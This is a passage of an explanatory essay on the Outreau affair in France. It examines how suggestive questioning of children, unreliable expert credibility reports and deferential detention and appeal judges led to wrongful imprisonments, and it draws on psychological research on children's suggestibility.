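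The clearest early warning concerned Jean-Marc Couvelard, the disabled man whom the boys had named in January 2001. He was 43 and could not speak intelligibly, cut up his own food or dress himself. A psychiatrist described his condition to the police on 6 March 2001, before most of the arrests, and two more experts agreed in June. His mother asked Burgaud to meet him, but by her account the judge threatened to send the police if she did not take her son to another examination. Couvelard never came under formal investigation. Yet the prosecutor eventually proposed to drop the accusations on the ground that he was not mentally responsible for his actions, rather than for lack of credible evidence.

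Odile Marécaux's lawyer spent most of 2002 trying to get a medical report from January 1999. A doctor had examined one of the Delay boys about two months after Marécaux allegedly raped him and had found no sign of abuse. This did not prove her innocent, because such injuries can heal within six weeks. Burgaud added a copy of the old file without the medical report, then refused a request for the rest. His successor also refused. The investigating chamber finally ordered it to be included in October, but Marécaux still went to trial.

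Each of these facts was evidence about the accusers' reliability as well as about one suspect. If the boys were wrong about Couvelard, they could also be wrong about Wiel. But the investigators treated each fact as a problem with one charge and kept using the same witnesses for the others.

They could also make too much of weak evidence when it pointed towards guilt. In June 2001 a social worker told police of a rumour in the nearby town of Samer that Alain Marécaux had shaved off his goatee and moustache. Police questioned his barber, who said that the beard had made the lower part of his face look rounder but that people who knew him would easily have recognised him. In the final submissions of March 2003, the prosecutor wrote that Marécaux had "cherché à modifier son apparence physique" (tried to change his appearance) and claimed that the barber had confirmed a substantial change in the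 outline of his face. The same passage appeared in the order sending him to trial. Lesigne later conceded that the wording was inappropriate.

### The murder of the Belgian girl

On 4 January 2002 Daniel Legrand junior, a suspect then in prison, wrote to Burgaud that Thierry Delay had raped and murdered a little Belgian girl. He had invented the story. He also wrote to the television channel France 3, which broadcast the news although police had asked it not to. Legrand had accidentally created a way to test a witness, which is rarely possible in a live investigation because nobody knows the right answers.

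On 9 January Burgaud read the letter to Badaoui and asked her whether it was true or invented. She said it was true and added that the girl had worn red shoes and a blue tracksuit with a white rabbit on the top. Police searched with mechanical diggers and a helicopter but found no body. Belgian police had no report of a missing girl who fitted the story.

On 19 February, Legrand admitted to Burgaud that he had invented the murder. He had noticed that Grenon had confessed and was free, and hoped that a confession would get him out too. He also wanted to trap Badaoui by showing that she would confirm a lie, and she did. According to a Belgian police note from March, a French officer had told the Belgian police that the murder was invented, that the children were making up all sorts of things after so many interviews, and that Badaoui said yes to everything, so nobody could rely on her.

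The test showed that Badaoui could confirm a false accusation once the judge had told her the story, and that vivid detail was no guide to whether she was telling the truth. It was only one observation, and it did not show that everything she said was false. Her account of what had happened to her own sons was largely true. But if she would confirm a false accusation as readily as a true one, her confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the statements of the two accusers who repeated her. In the example above, the neighbour's probability of guilt would then fall from 20% back to just under 5%.

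On 19 April Burgaud split the murder off into a separate case, when he could have gone back through the file and looked for every accusation that Badaoui had made only after someone suggested it to her. The decision was administrative, so the defence could not appeal it. It also removed the papers on the murder, which were the best evidence about the main witness, from the file that the lawyers could read and the trial court would use. Defence lawyers thought that he and the prosecutor had separated the murder to save the main case. Houillon suspected that Burgaud was also in a hurry, since he had learned that month that he would be moving to Paris. In 2006 Thierry Delay was still under formal investigation for the imaginary murder, according to one of the lawyers.

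### The warnings

Burgaud told the inquiry in February 2006 that nobody at the time had told him he was on the wrong track ("Personne à l'époque ne m'a dit que je faisais fausse route"). He said he meant the local prosecutor, the chief prosecutor at the court of appeal and the investigating chamber.

Maurice Marlière, a custody judge who had been an investigating judge, said he had told Burgaud directly that he disagreed with the grouped confrontations. Two lawyers also went to see Burgaud one evening to suggest separate hearings with more open-ended questions. One of them, Fabienne Roy-Nansion, represented Delplanque, so the proposal came partly from the accusers' side. Burgaud replied politely that the idea was not stupid but that he did not agree with it.

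François-Xavier Masson, the police commissioner who directed the inquiries, soon concluded that if investigators kept listening to Badaoui, half of Outreau would be suspects and the other half victims. He said he had discussed this with Burgaud and that the police had stressed the risk of continuing to arrest everyone she named. In his final report of July 2002, he wrote that his officers had found no structured network and that the truth seemed "beaucoup plus simple et beaucoup plus sordide" (much simpler and much more sordid). Burgaud had received a draft of the report and made no comments.

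By 2002 Lesigne could also see that the children were identifying almost anybody, including people they came across in a supermarket. He discussed this with Burgaud, and as a result several newly accused people escaped formal investigation. But although the investigators had begun to doubt the witnesses, they did not reopen the cases they had already built on them. In August Sandrine Lavier's lawyer listed fourteen adults who faced accusations as serious as those against his client but were not under formal investigation. He asked whether she would have escaped too if the accusers had named her later.

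The justice ministry told the inquiry that the president of the Boulogne court offered Burgaud a second investigating judge in May 2002. Burgaud answered that he had not asked for one and would prefer some other way of reducing his workload. The president of the investigating chamber raised the same idea that spring, partly because another judge would bring a fresh view of the case. Burgaud said that he had regular exchanges with the prosecutor, Lesigne. But Lesigne had believed in the network since at least June 2001, and he never asked for additional inquiries or appealed against any of Burgaud's orders during the investigation.

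Burgaud declared the investigation complete on 7 August 2002 and left for Paris. His successor, Cyril Lacombe, took over in early September and rejected several pending defence requests the day after he was officially installed. On 13 March 2003 he signed the order committing the defendants for trial, most of it copied from the prosecutor's submissions, and on 1 July the investigating chamber sent them to the assize court.

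### Burgaud's defence

Burgaud told the inquiry that he had worked "honestly, without taking sides", The Irish Times reported. There is no good reason to doubt that he believed this. The boys had suffered terrible crimes, their first accusations were true, and two neighbours had confessed. Sixty-four magistrates dealt with the case at some stage. When asked, Burgaud said that judges leaving magistrates' school were not ready for such work, and that he would now investigate differently.

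His claim that nobody had warned him is true only of the people who could have overruled him. Marlière had no power over how he ran his hearings, the lawyers could only make requests, and the police worked under his instructions. He could ignore their warnings without breaking a rule, and the people with authority over the case told him, in effect, to carry on.

But he also had doubts. He told the inquiry that there had been doubts "practically from the beginning", in Marlowe's translation. As an example, he described a boy who had accused the priest, giving dates and places that proved wrong, and then admitted that the accusation was false. Wiel nevertheless spent more than two and a half years in prison. AFP's *French judge rapped over child sex trial fiasco* (2009) reported that the magistrates' disciplinary council gave Burgaud an official reprimand, the lightest penalty available, in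 April 2009.

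## Children's statements and psychological experts at Outreau

The Delay boys correctly accused their parents and another couple, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, who confessed, but they also wrongly accused many other people. Most of these accusations passed through foster carers, social workers and other children before they reached the investigating judge, and hardly anyone recorded the questions that had prompted them.

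### The foster carers' lists

Social services placed more than twenty children with foster carers. When a child said something, the carers reported it to a social worker, and the service passed it on to the prosecutor. Carers were instructed to write down spontaneous remarks and ask no questions. But the head of the local service admitted to the Assemblée nationale inquiry in 2006 that practice varied from carer to carer and that their training was "un peu rapide" (a bit quick).

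A social services note of 7 June 2001 shows how an accusation could grow. One of the boys mentioned a doctor. His carer asked what the doctor did, and the boy said, "he treated me". When she pressed him a little, he said the doctor had abused him. She then rang his brother's carer, and the brother also remembered a doctor and gave a name. A third carer, who lived opposite the second, reported that the girl staying with her was afraid of the doctor. A doctor of the same name had signed the girl's health record because he was her family doctor. Three children in three homes therefore appeared to have implicated the same man. None of the eighteen people placed under formal investigation was a doctor.

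Eight days later the second carer sent in two handwritten lists. The boy had written the first, which contained only names and family relationships. The carer had written the second, which gave fifteen names and what the boy had said about each. One entry was "Dany legrand – en Belgique", more than two months before Badaoui told Burgaud about a Daniel Legrand in Belgium. The nickname "Dany le grand" may have begun to turn into a surname here. The boy also wrote of a "madame marico" whose first name he did not know. In the carers' version she became Odile Marescaux, the wife of a bailiff with an office in Samer and a house in Wirwignes.

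Anyone reading that version would have thought the boy knew the family well. Each round of questions also taught him names, jobs and addresses that he could give to the police. In December 2001, when Burgaud asked one boy who had hurt him, the boy recited 27 names. His carer added that he had told her there were about forty.

She said she had believed him with caution and had set traps for him. Her own son had once offered him two desserts if he would say he had lied, and he had refused. But this tested only whether he would take back an accusation in a home where the adults believed it.

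The inquiry did not blame the carers for believing the children, whom they had given a safe home. The carers wanted to pass on only precise information that a child had repeated, but in trying to get it they destroyed the spontaneity of the children's statements. The inquiry was more critical of their supervisors. It also found no document in which a magistrate or police officer asked how the carers were obtaining so much information.

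The children also talked to each other. Several lived in Samer and went to the same schools, and twins approached one of the Delay boys in the canteen to tell him about abuse. The boys who had made the most accusations waited together because police had summoned them at the same time. During one wait in November 2001, a carer said hello to a man coming out of a room, and a boy immediately said that the man had abused him. A few days later, the boy said he had recognised three men there, two of them coming out of the toilets. Social services reported all this to the prosecutor, but the orders sending the suspects to trial did not mention it.

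### A hundred interviews, seven recordings

Between March 2001 and July 2002, police and the judge questioned 44 children in about a hundred interviews, including seven each with two of the Delay boys. On 6 March 2001, the juvenile unit in Boulogne questioned sixteen children, some of whom had watched officers arrest their parents that morning. It began at 7.25 with a four-year-old girl. Captain Wallet, the only member of the unit trained in interviewing children, conducted ten of the interviews.

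The boys' stories changed as the investigation did. Dominique Wiel, the priest, became a central figure in them after his arrest, while Jean-Marc, the disabled man, featured less and less from November 2001. The account of trips to Belgium developed only in the summer of 2001. No child mentioned a murder until the younger Legrand had invented one. Memories of real events can also become clearer or fade, but one would not expect them to follow a police inquiry so closely.

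Other children denied the accusations, telling police "I don't know these people" or "he's lying". Their denials made nobody more sceptical of the children who accused. Wallet told Jean-Marc Couvelard's mother that her son could not have done what a child described, and that it must have been somebody else. She told the inquiry that he might also have considered that the child was talking nonsense.

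Burgaud questioned a few of the children himself and began several interviews by reminding the child of earlier statements. Children find it hard to give a different account when an adult has just read the earlier one to them.

Since 1998 the law had required officers to film interviews with child victims of sexual offences unless the child refused, but at Outreau they filmed only seven. Officers usually noted in a few words that the child had refused, but they also lacked equipment, so they may well have encouraged the refusals. A working group led by Jean-Olivier Viout, chief prosecutor at the Lyon appeal court, found the same pattern elsewhere. According to its *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements* (Ministère de la Justice, 2005), 328 of 336 children in one department near Paris had supposedly refused in 2003, while in some other units more than 80% agreed.

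Burgaud filmed none of his own interviews. He reasoned that a camera would add to the children's trauma because the abusers had filmed the rapes. This was considerate, but nobody ever found a film of the abuse. He relied on a disputed part of the children's story to justify not making recordings that could have helped to test it.

### What experiments show about suggestion

Psychologists had already measured how far such questioning could mislead young children. In *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (1995), Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci sent a stranger called Sam Stone to visit 176 children aged three to six at their nurseries. He stayed for two minutes and damaged nothing. Some children had heard stories about his clumsiness before the visit. Over the ten weeks after it, some children had four interviews with questions implying that he had torn a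 book and dirtied a teddy bear. A new interviewer then asked all the children what had happened.

Among those who had heard the stories and the leading questions, 46% of the three- and four-year-olds and 30% of the older children described the damage without prompting. When the interviewer asked directly about the book and the bear, 72% of the younger group blamed Sam Stone, and 21% still said they had seen him do it after the interviewer gently expressed doubt. Children who had heard neither the stories nor the leading questions made no false accusations without prompting, and only 10% of the younger ones made one when asked directly. So young children can be accurate witnesses if adults have not influenced them first.

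The McMartin case in California began in 1983, when a mother accused a nursery school teacher of molesting her son. Police wrote to about 200 families and asked them to question their children. Therapists interviewed some 400 children and concluded that more than 350 were victims. Some children described secret tunnels and the killing of animals. Prosecutors charged seven members of staff, but the proceedings ended in 1990 without a conviction.

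At Outreau, by contrast, some of the children really were victims, which made the false accusations harder to recognise. In the McMartin case, the therapists had filmed their interviews, so jurors could watch the questioning and researchers could copy it. *More Than Suggestion* (1998), by Sena Garven, James Wood, Roy Malpass and a colleague, tested the therapists' methods on children aged three to six. A week after a visitor had read the children a story, the researchers asked one group misleading questions about him. With another group they also used methods from the McMartin tapes, such as praising accusations, expressing disappointment at denials and saying what other children had already reported. The interviews lasted about five minutes, and the first group agreed with 17% of the false claims and the second with 58%.

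Garven, Wood and Malpass then isolated the effect of praise and disapproval in *Allegations of Wrongdoing* (2000), a study of 120 children aged five to seven. Praise and disapproval raised the rate of false accusations about ordinary acts from 12% to 35%, and the rate for fantastic claims, such as that the visitor had taken the child away in a helicopter, from 5% to 52%. In a second interview without praise or disapproval, the children repeated what they had said. A child repeating an account to a neutral officer months later is therefore weak evidence that the first version was true.

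These studies cannot provide an error rate for Outreau. Researchers can't ethically suggest to children that somebody raped them, and children may resist such a suggestion more than one about a torn book. Some of the Outreau children were also older than those in the experiments. But the experiments show that a child can give a detailed false account without meaning to deceive, after adults have used methods that seem kind.

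The best-studied remedy is an interview script that Michael Lamb and others developed at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). The interviewer first tells the child that "I don't know" is a good answer and that it's fine to correct an adult. The child practises by describing a neutral event, such as a recent birthday. The interviewer then asks the child what happened, follows up with open questions about what the child has mentioned, and leaves yes-or-no questions until the end. In their 2007 review of field studies in several countries, Lamb and colleagues found that interviewers using the script asked at least three times as many open questions and about half as many suggestive or multiple-choice ones. A 2015 meta-analysis by Benia and colleagues also found that the script increased open questioning.

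The script improves only the interview. It might have saved some of the sixteen children questioned in March 2001 from leading questions, but it could not have undone the effects of months of conversations with carers, brothers and schoolfriends.

Outreau's problems were avoidable in a large French abuse case. In 2005 an assize court in Angers convicted 62 adults in a case with more child victims than Outreau. Its presiding judge, Éric Maréchal, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the investigating judge had filmed every interview with a child, producing 40 recordings. The court watched 38 of these and 21 of the 43 made by police, about forty hours in all. Some defendants had also confessed, so the recordings may not explain the convictions. But filming evidently did not stop children from testifying, and it let the court see how they had answered.

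### Eighty-four expert reports

With no physical evidence against most of the suspects, the magistrates relied heavily on psychology. Between 2001 and 2004, Burgaud and the president of the assize court obtained 84 reports from psychiatrists and psychologists, the latter of whom are not medical doctors in France.

Burgaud asked the experts whether each suspect had the character traits of a "sexual abuser". The psychiatrists answered no for all eighteen, but they added that caution was needed with Wiel and the elder Legrand because the two men had not admitted the facts. The men could hardly have rebutted this, since an innocent person would also deny the accusations.

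Michel Emirzé, the only psychologist who examined the suspects in 2001, did find such traits. His list had thirteen, including emotional immaturity, some aggressiveness and "certain difficulties in sexuality", and any two were enough to fit the profile. He found the profile in everyone except Grenon, Pierre Martel, Christian Godard and the elder Legrand. That included three of the four people whom the courts finally convicted (75%) and eleven of the other fourteen (79%). The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so the profile was very slightly less common among the convicted. The sample is tiny, and the inquiry elsewhere counts ten positive findings instead of fourteen, but on these figures the profile was useless as evidence. Emirzé told the inquiry that Outreau had made him question himself and that there is no medically recognised standard abuser personality.

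The magistrates used the finding anyway. The documents sending Wiel, Sandrine Lavier and Thierry Dausque to trial mention the psychologist's conclusion but omit the psychiatrists' opposite one.

Burgaud also asked how credible the children's statements were. The psychologist Marie-Christine Gryson-Dejehansart examined sixteen children in 2001 and found all of them credible. She looked for signs that a child was reliving a trauma, and applied a checklist from Statement Validity Assessment, a method of judging accounts by features such as coherence and incidental detail.

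When doubts grew in early 2002, Burgaud ordered new reports by pairs of experts, which could have been a real check. But he appointed Gryson-Dejehansart again for the four Delay boys and Emirzé again for the adults, and each recommended the colleague who joined them. Gryson-Dejehansart's colleague, the psychology professor Jean-Luc Viaux, later told the inquiry that the question of credibility was absurd and that he had not answered it. In their joint reports, the two avoided the word "credibility" but wrote, in nearly identical terms for all four boys, that their statements met accepted criteria of validity. They had differed over wording and method but did not record this, although the law required experts to state any disagreements or reservations. The second signature therefore made the reports look more reliable without adding an independent opinion. This is an example of correlated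 error, in which several checkers make the same mistake because they share a source, a method or an origin.

The adults received less attention. Emirzé and Serge Raymond saw Badaoui, Grenon, Delplanque and the younger Legrand all on 11 July 2002, in at least three places. They wrote three of the four reports that day, each with half a page of analysis and half a page of conclusions. They found all four credible, although Legrand had by then admitted inventing the murder that Badaoui had confirmed.

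Two experts did express doubts. In February 2002 Emile Leprêtre sat in on a police interview with a girl and found her "totally credible". In March he watched her wander around the office touching things as she described the murder, which she placed in a car park. He now thought that she mainly wanted the officer's attention and that her credibility was limited. Another psychologist, working on a separate case, thought a child's accusations against Wiel were not very credible. The magistrates drew no conclusions from either report.

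Defence lawyers could not obtain a second opinion. Burgaud refused all but four requests for a further or competing psychological or psychiatric report, and those four concerned work already in progress. The investigating chamber rejected every appeal. Odile Marécaux complained that the psychologist had described her husband to their child as the child's attacker. A new examination was refused on the ground that there was no reason to doubt the psychologist's objectivity. When Alain Marécaux asked the court to hear the family's doctors about the credibility of one of his children, the court refused because the psychologist had already found the child credible.

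At the trial in Saint-Omer, defence lawyers showed that Gryson-Dejehansart chaired an association for child victims that received money from the department of Pas-de-Calais, a civil party in the case. The court replaced her. She said the money covered only volunteers' expenses and that local magistrates had known about the association.

### Why an expert cannot certify the truth

Clinicians called a witness "credible" if they found no sign of delusion, compulsive lying or another condition that would distort the account. The Ministère de la Justice working group pointed out that such a witness can still lie or repeat what someone else has suggested. Lawyers and judges tended to take "credible" to mean "true". In June 2002 the investigating chamber wrote that a credible statement could be a lie, yet a year later it sent the suspects to trial on a file that relied on the children's "entire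 credibility".

Signs of trauma could not solve the problem either. The Delay boys had suffered terrible abuse, so a competent psychologist would expect to find trauma whether or not Wiel had taken part. The symptoms were evidence that somebody had hurt the boys, but they gave almost no information about who else was there.

Checklists for assessing the content of a statement have some value, but Aldert Vrij's 2005 review of 37 studies found that the criteria used in Statement Validity Assessment were wrong in about 30% of laboratory judgements. The criteria work best at separating memories from deliberate inventions, but a child who has sincerely absorbed a suggestion may give plenty of convincing detail. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of the children in their study to more than a hundred researchers and clinicians, who could not reliably tell which accounts of Sam Stone's visit were accurate.

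The working group recommended dropping the word "credibility", and a ministry circular told magistrates to do so in May 2005. The group proposed six tasks for the expert instead. One was to examine how the accusation had come out and what might have influenced it. This would have been very useful at Outreau, where no expert had assessed the effect of the children's conversations with each other, the television news or the Delays' horror and pornographic videos. But another task was to say whether changes in the child's mental life could suggest sexual abuse, and a judge could easily read a "yes" as the old finding of credibility.

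### Did Outreau teach courts to distrust children?

The courts recognised twelve children as victims, but the acquittals have tended to overshadow this. Child-protection advocates argue that the affair led French courts to doubt children who accuse adults. In 2026 an Assemblée nationale inquiry into the handling of incest called Viaux as a witness, partly to discuss the affair's effect on how courts treat children's accounts.

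Édouard Durand, a children's judge who had co-chaired a national commission on incest, argues in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2026) that believing the child is the only rational response. He describes a trap in which adults urge children to speak and then ask why anyone should believe them. His commission estimated that 160,000 children suffer sexual violence each year, while courts convict about 2,000 adults. Between 2017 and 2024, prosecutors dropped the cases of 64% of the adults they dealt with for rape or sexual assault of minors, mostly for lack of evidence.

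These figures show that most abusers escape punishment, but not that Outreau is the reason, because they include no years before the affair. Many abusers also escape punishment because their cases never reach a court. Investigators identify only about 22,300 suspects a year. A judge's distrust cannot explain why a child never told anyone, though publicity about Outreau may have discouraged some children from speaking.

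Trends over time are better evidence, but they are mixed. Rape convictions fell by about 40% between 2007 and 2016, according to justice ministry figures published in 2018. That fits the advocates' claim, but the figures included adult victims, and prosecutors were treating many rapes as lesser offences to get them through the courts faster. Éric Dupond-Moretti, a former justice minister who had defended one of the Outreau accused, told the inquiry that convictions for incestuous rape more than doubled between 2017 and 2023 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2026). Yet LCP's *Inceste* (2026) reported that courts convicted only 1,406 people of incestuous rape or sexual assault in 2024, against 19,254 recorded acts of sexual violence against minors within families. Outreau may well have made some judges more sceptical, but nobody has shown how large the effect was.

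Dupond-Moretti said that 99% of accusations correspond to something real, a figure that can only be a guess, but he still wanted courts to test each one. He cited a girl who had said "Papa a fait mal" (Daddy hurt) after her father fell while getting out of the bath. Adults turned this into "Papa m'a fait mal" (Daddy hurt me), and a doctor wrongly reported an injury.

Durand's argument is most persuasive when a child makes an unprompted accusation against one parent. The Delay boys' first accusations were of this kind, and the authorities were right to act on them. The argument is much less helpful for assessing a list of 27 names that a child has compiled with an adult's help, or for deciding what to do when one child accuses and another denies.

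Careful questioning can also help to convict abusers. *Do Case Outcomes Change When Investigative Interviewing Practices Change?* (Margaret-Ellen Pipe and colleagues, 2013) compared cases in Salt Lake City from before and after detectives adopted the NICHD script. Prosecutors filed charges more often afterwards, and more of the cases that went to trial ended in conviction. Other changes over the same period may have contributed, but the study gives no sign that less suggestive interviews let more abusers go free.

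## Why detention judges and the appeal chamber did not stop the Outreau case

Burgaud gathered the children's statements and the experts' reports, but only a custody judge could jail anyone on that evidence, and the investigating chamber at Douai could overrule both judges. Custody judges at Boulogne jailed every suspect except Karine Duchochois and granted every extension that Burgaud and his successor requested. Éric Dupond-Moretti told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that none of the sixty or so magistrates who had seen the file had raised the alarm.

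### Time in custody

The thirteen people finally acquitted and François Mourmand spent very different lengths of time in custody:

| Suspect | Time in custody |
|---|---|
| Thierry Dausque | 39 months |
| Franck Lavier | 37 months |
| Sandrine Lavier, Pierre Martel, Dominique Wiel, Daniel Legrand senior, Daniel Legrand junior | more than 30 months each |
| David Brunet | more than 24 months |
| Alain Marécaux | 23 months |
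| Roselyne Godard | 16 months |
| François Mourmand | 14 months, until his death |
| Odile Marécaux | 7 months |
| Christian Godard | 3 months |
| Karine Duchochois | none |

People convicted of a *crime* in 2004 had spent about 24 months in custody on average, and at least seven of these suspects were held longer than that. Eight of them were in prison for the entire 21 months between August 2002, when Burgaud declared the investigation complete, and May 2004, when the trial opened. Hardly any new evidence was added to the file in that time.

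The inquiry's report gives the number of release requests as 363, but this is probably a misprint for 323. The report counts 158 requests before the committal order of 13 March 2003 and 165 after it, which makes 323, and a footnote elsewhere in the report gives the same total.

Wiel made 129 of the 165 later requests, and the chamber refused them all. His lawyer supported only two of them with observations. Dausque and Franck Lavier spent the longest in custody. Dausque made three requests in his first two years in prison and Lavier made one, but Wiel's experience suggests that asking more often would not have helped them much.

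### The custody judge

Maurice Marlière made most of the detention decisions, and his colleague Jocelyne Rubantel made some. Boulogne was near the Sangatte refugee camp, so both judges spent their mornings on hearings about the detention of foreigners and their afternoons on fast-track trials. Requests to jail suspects often came in the evening, after the police and the investigating judge had finished with them.

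Marlière said he had got home at one or two in the morning several times, with another hearing at nine. Rubantel described hearings at one in the morning when neither she nor the suspect had eaten and everyone else there seemed to want to finish quickly. The law set no minimum time for reading the file and, by her account, did not let her postpone the decision until the next day.

A suspect could ask for time to prepare, and the custody judge could then jail them for up to four working days before the hearing. No suspect at Outreau seems to have asked for this. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport du groupe de travail chargé de tirer les enseignements du traitement* (2005) explains that lawyers found it hard to persuade a client to accept even a few days in prison. It proposed letting the judge order the delay and use it to check facts such as where the suspect could live.

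The official records of these detention hearings are four or five lines long and nearly always use the same wording. Sandrine Lavier's record also includes her statement "Je n'ai rien fait" (I haven't done anything). She had no lawyer at that hearing or at the two that extended her detention.

When a detainee later asked for release, the custody judge had three working days to decide and could not meet the detainee. Wiel's first lawyer asked Marlière to hear his client in person, and Marlière told him by phone that the law allowed this only before the investigating chamber. Rubantel first saw the accused on television, during the trial. She regretted that she could not watch Burgaud's interviews and judge people's reactions for herself.

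Watching the suspects probably would not have helped much, since Burgaud saw their reactions and was not persuaded. Meeting them would have been more useful as a chance to ask questions Burgaud had not asked. But Marlière told the inquiry that the law allowed a custody judge to read about the facts but not to discuss them with the suspect or the lawyer. Lesigne, the prosecutor, read the law the same way.

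When the inquiry's chairman asked which article stated this, Marlière conceded that it might not be written literally and that his reading of Article 145 might be too narrow. Under that article, the judge must decide "au vu des éléments du dossier" (in the light of the contents of the file), which seems to require assessing the evidence. Some custody judges elsewhere did examine the evidence, and a few would extend detention only if the investigating judge carried out particular inquiries. Practice was inconsistent even at Boulogne, where the custody judge refused Wiel a public hearing in November 2002 partly because the arguments would necessarily deal with the substance of the case.

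Marlière himself sometimes examined the facts. In May 2002 he released Christian Godard, saying that facts in a brief of about twenty pages from Godard's lawyer had persuaded him. A junior prosecutor, Véronique Carré, opposed Burgaud's request to detain Duchochois, who stayed out of prison. This was the only time during the judicial investigation that the prosecution and Burgaud disagreed.

Both times, the custody judge had heard an argument against detention from someone who had examined the case separately. This suggests that the custody judges could refuse detention when someone gave them a reason to. But two decisions are not much evidence, and the cases against these two late arrivals may have been weaker.

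### Denial as a ground for detention

Grenon spent less than six months in prison. A custody judge released her against Burgaud's advice, and the investigating chamber upheld the decision, noting that she had confessed, had no criminal record and was living with her parents, away from the estate. The younger Legrand, who was about her age, also had no record and had never lived on the estate, but he denied everything and stayed in prison.

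The custody judges repeatedly wrote in their orders that suspects were likely to flee because they faced heavy sentences and because of their "système de défense" (line of defence), which was that they were innocent. In October 2002 the prosecutor asked to detain Wiel for another six months, arguing that he still disputed his guilt and that the young victims were easily influenced. Lacombe, Burgaud's successor, copied this passage word for word into his own request, and Marlière granted it.

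This reasoning makes some sense, because a guilty person who denies a crime has more reason to pressure witnesses than one who has confessed. But an innocent person will also deny it, and can remove this ground for detention only by lying. The orders did not identify the people at risk or explain why a ban on contacting them would not be enough. In April 2002 the investigating chamber kept Roselyne Godard in prison to stop her from influencing the children or colluding with the rest of the network. The children were in foster care under the supervision of social services, and almost all the supposed members of the network, including her husband, were in prison.

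The network itself also became a reason for detention. In May 2002 a custody judge extended Franck Lavier's detention partly because investigators had uncovered a structured paedophile network, and because media coverage had made the public disturbance worse. Ten weeks later Masson reported that the police had found none. The judge had taken Burgaud's theory as an established fact and used it to decide whether Burgaud should be allowed to keep his suspect. (Psychologists have separately tested whether ordering detention makes people surer of a suspect's guilt.)

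### The investigating chamber

Didier Beauvais, who presided over the investigating chamber at Douai, told the inquiry that the chamber issued more than 2,600 decisions a year. He had four colleagues, one of them part-time. They sat three times a week and heard about 25 cases each time, and the law gave them between ten and twenty days to decide a detention appeal. Usually one member studied each file and reported to the others, with two or three days at best to study about eight files.

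When Alain and Odile Marécaux appealed against their detention, the file already ran to seven or eight volumes. Beauvais had it for about 48 hours. He had to write his report while Odile Marécaux's lawyer wrote his brief, and the two men passed volumes back and forth in a shared office.

At the hearing, the law allowed lawyers only "observations sommaires" (summary observations). Philippe Lescène, who represented Sandrine Lavier, said judges quickly interrupted lawyers who went further. Lawyers could also file a written brief, but did so in only a little over half of the detention appeals during the investigation. The Marécaux couple and Martel almost always had a brief, while the younger Legrand had none for his three appearances. Mourmand appeared eight times without a lawyer and had one brief. The defence was therefore partly responsible for the failure, though the State paid a legal-aid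 lawyer only €42 for a hearing before the custody judge.

Beauvais could also reject appeals about investigative acts without consulting his colleagues. He rejected six of eleven such appeals this way. Three were inadmissible, but the other three concerned confrontations and a second psychological opinion. Beauvais told the inquiry that he had rejected an appeal alone on the merits only once.

Houillon examined the appeal chamber's rulings from May 2001 to April 2003 on the detention of seven suspects. The chamber confirmed the lower judge's decision in 60 of 67 rulings (90%). The sample is not random, and it includes Myriam Badaoui, who was guilty. Custody judges across France also approved about 90% of requests to jail suspects between 2001 and 2004.

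Rubantel pointed out that prosecutors and investigating judges had already dropped the weaker requests, so custody judges' frequent agreement did not prove they were careless. She was right that the rate alone cannot settle the question, which also depends on how many detainees courts later acquitted. The justice ministry could not supply that figure, or a national figure for how often investigating chambers confirmed decisions.

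Sylvie Karas, a member of the appeal chamber, asked why she should go further if she had read a colleague's decision, looked at the evidence it cited and agreed with it. That is a reasonable way to check whether a decision follows from its reasons, but it will not uncover evidence that the colleague left out or that nobody collected.

The outcome could depend on which judges sat. In April 2002 the chamber refused to release Roselyne Godard and did not check whether her brother could take her in. Four months later a panel with different members freed her on condition that she live with him. Wiel's sister, who lived near Paris, offered to house him, but the chamber disregarded the offer and kept him in prison.

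On 25 October 2002, ruling on two defence appeals, the chamber ordered the missing medical report on one of the Delay boys to be added to the file but refused Thierry Dausque a new confrontation. Dausque had faced his three accusers without a lawyer, but the chamber reasoned that he had been able to answer them "parfaitement" (perfectly well) and that nothing new had happened since. It was more willing to add a document that a lawyer could name than to consider that the existing evidence might look different if somebody else had asked the questions.

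The ministry's working group found that many chamber presidents could not supervise investigating judges in depth. It proposed that chambers review every detention every six months, even if nobody requested it. The government later promised "un véritable contrôle" (real oversight) by the chambers, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2006) records.

### A copied order and a habit of deference

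Lesigne completed his final submissions on 6 March 2003. A week later Lacombe signed a 93-page order sending the suspects to trial, and almost all of it was Lesigne's text. Lesigne had accused one suspect of a "volonté de nomination" (a desire for nomination), presumably meaning "domination", and Lacombe repeated the phrase. Both men also accused Franck Lavier of raping several children between September 1998 and May 2000, including his own son, who was born in August 2000.

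Lacombe denied that this was copying and pasting. He said he had repeated the prosecutor's analysis in full where he agreed with it, and that the mistake about the child was an oversight. Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who presided over the appeal trial in Paris, said that investigating judges copied the prosecutor's submissions in 95% of cases. Her figure can only be an estimate, but it suggests that Lacombe was following a common practice.

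A judge who adopts one party's text fails in the duty to weigh both sides. The defence then has nobody to persuade until the case reaches the investigating chamber. The chamber did correct the charge concerning Lavier's son, but a date of birth in the file was enough to reveal that error.

Lacombe departed from Lesigne's text on one important point. Lesigne had wanted to drop all the rape and sexual assault charges against Odile Marécaux, but Lacombe sent her to trial on charges of raping two of the Delay boys. Lesigne appealed, but his superiors in Douai called for a trial concerning all four boys, and the chamber upheld the decision to try her.

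The inquiry used the term *suivisme judiciaire*, or judicial deference, for the wider habit of confirming the last magistrate's decision because it is easier or because there is no time to do otherwise. The day after his installation, Lacombe refused requests including one from Alain Marécaux's lawyer for the professional diaries that might show when Marécaux had dealt with the Delays as a bailiff. Badaoui said this was in 1998, and Marécaux said 1995 or 1996. Lacombe replied that the diaries had probably been destroyed or thrown away, so there was no need to search for them. He also refused to question the French officer who had told the Belgian police that the murder was invented, although his order shows that he had read the Belgian report.

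That day Lacombe also refused Sandrine Lavier's request for separate confrontations with her accusers. He wrote that Burgaud had already ruled on the same request and that nothing new had happened since. But separate confrontations might have brought something new to light.

### Why three checks can be worth little more than one

Suppose that an investigating judge asks to jail 1,000 people who are in fact innocent, and that a custody judge, an appeal panel and a prosecutor each fail to notice 30% of such errors. If their failures are independent, the first check misses 300 errors, the second misses 90 of those and the third misses 27:

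0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

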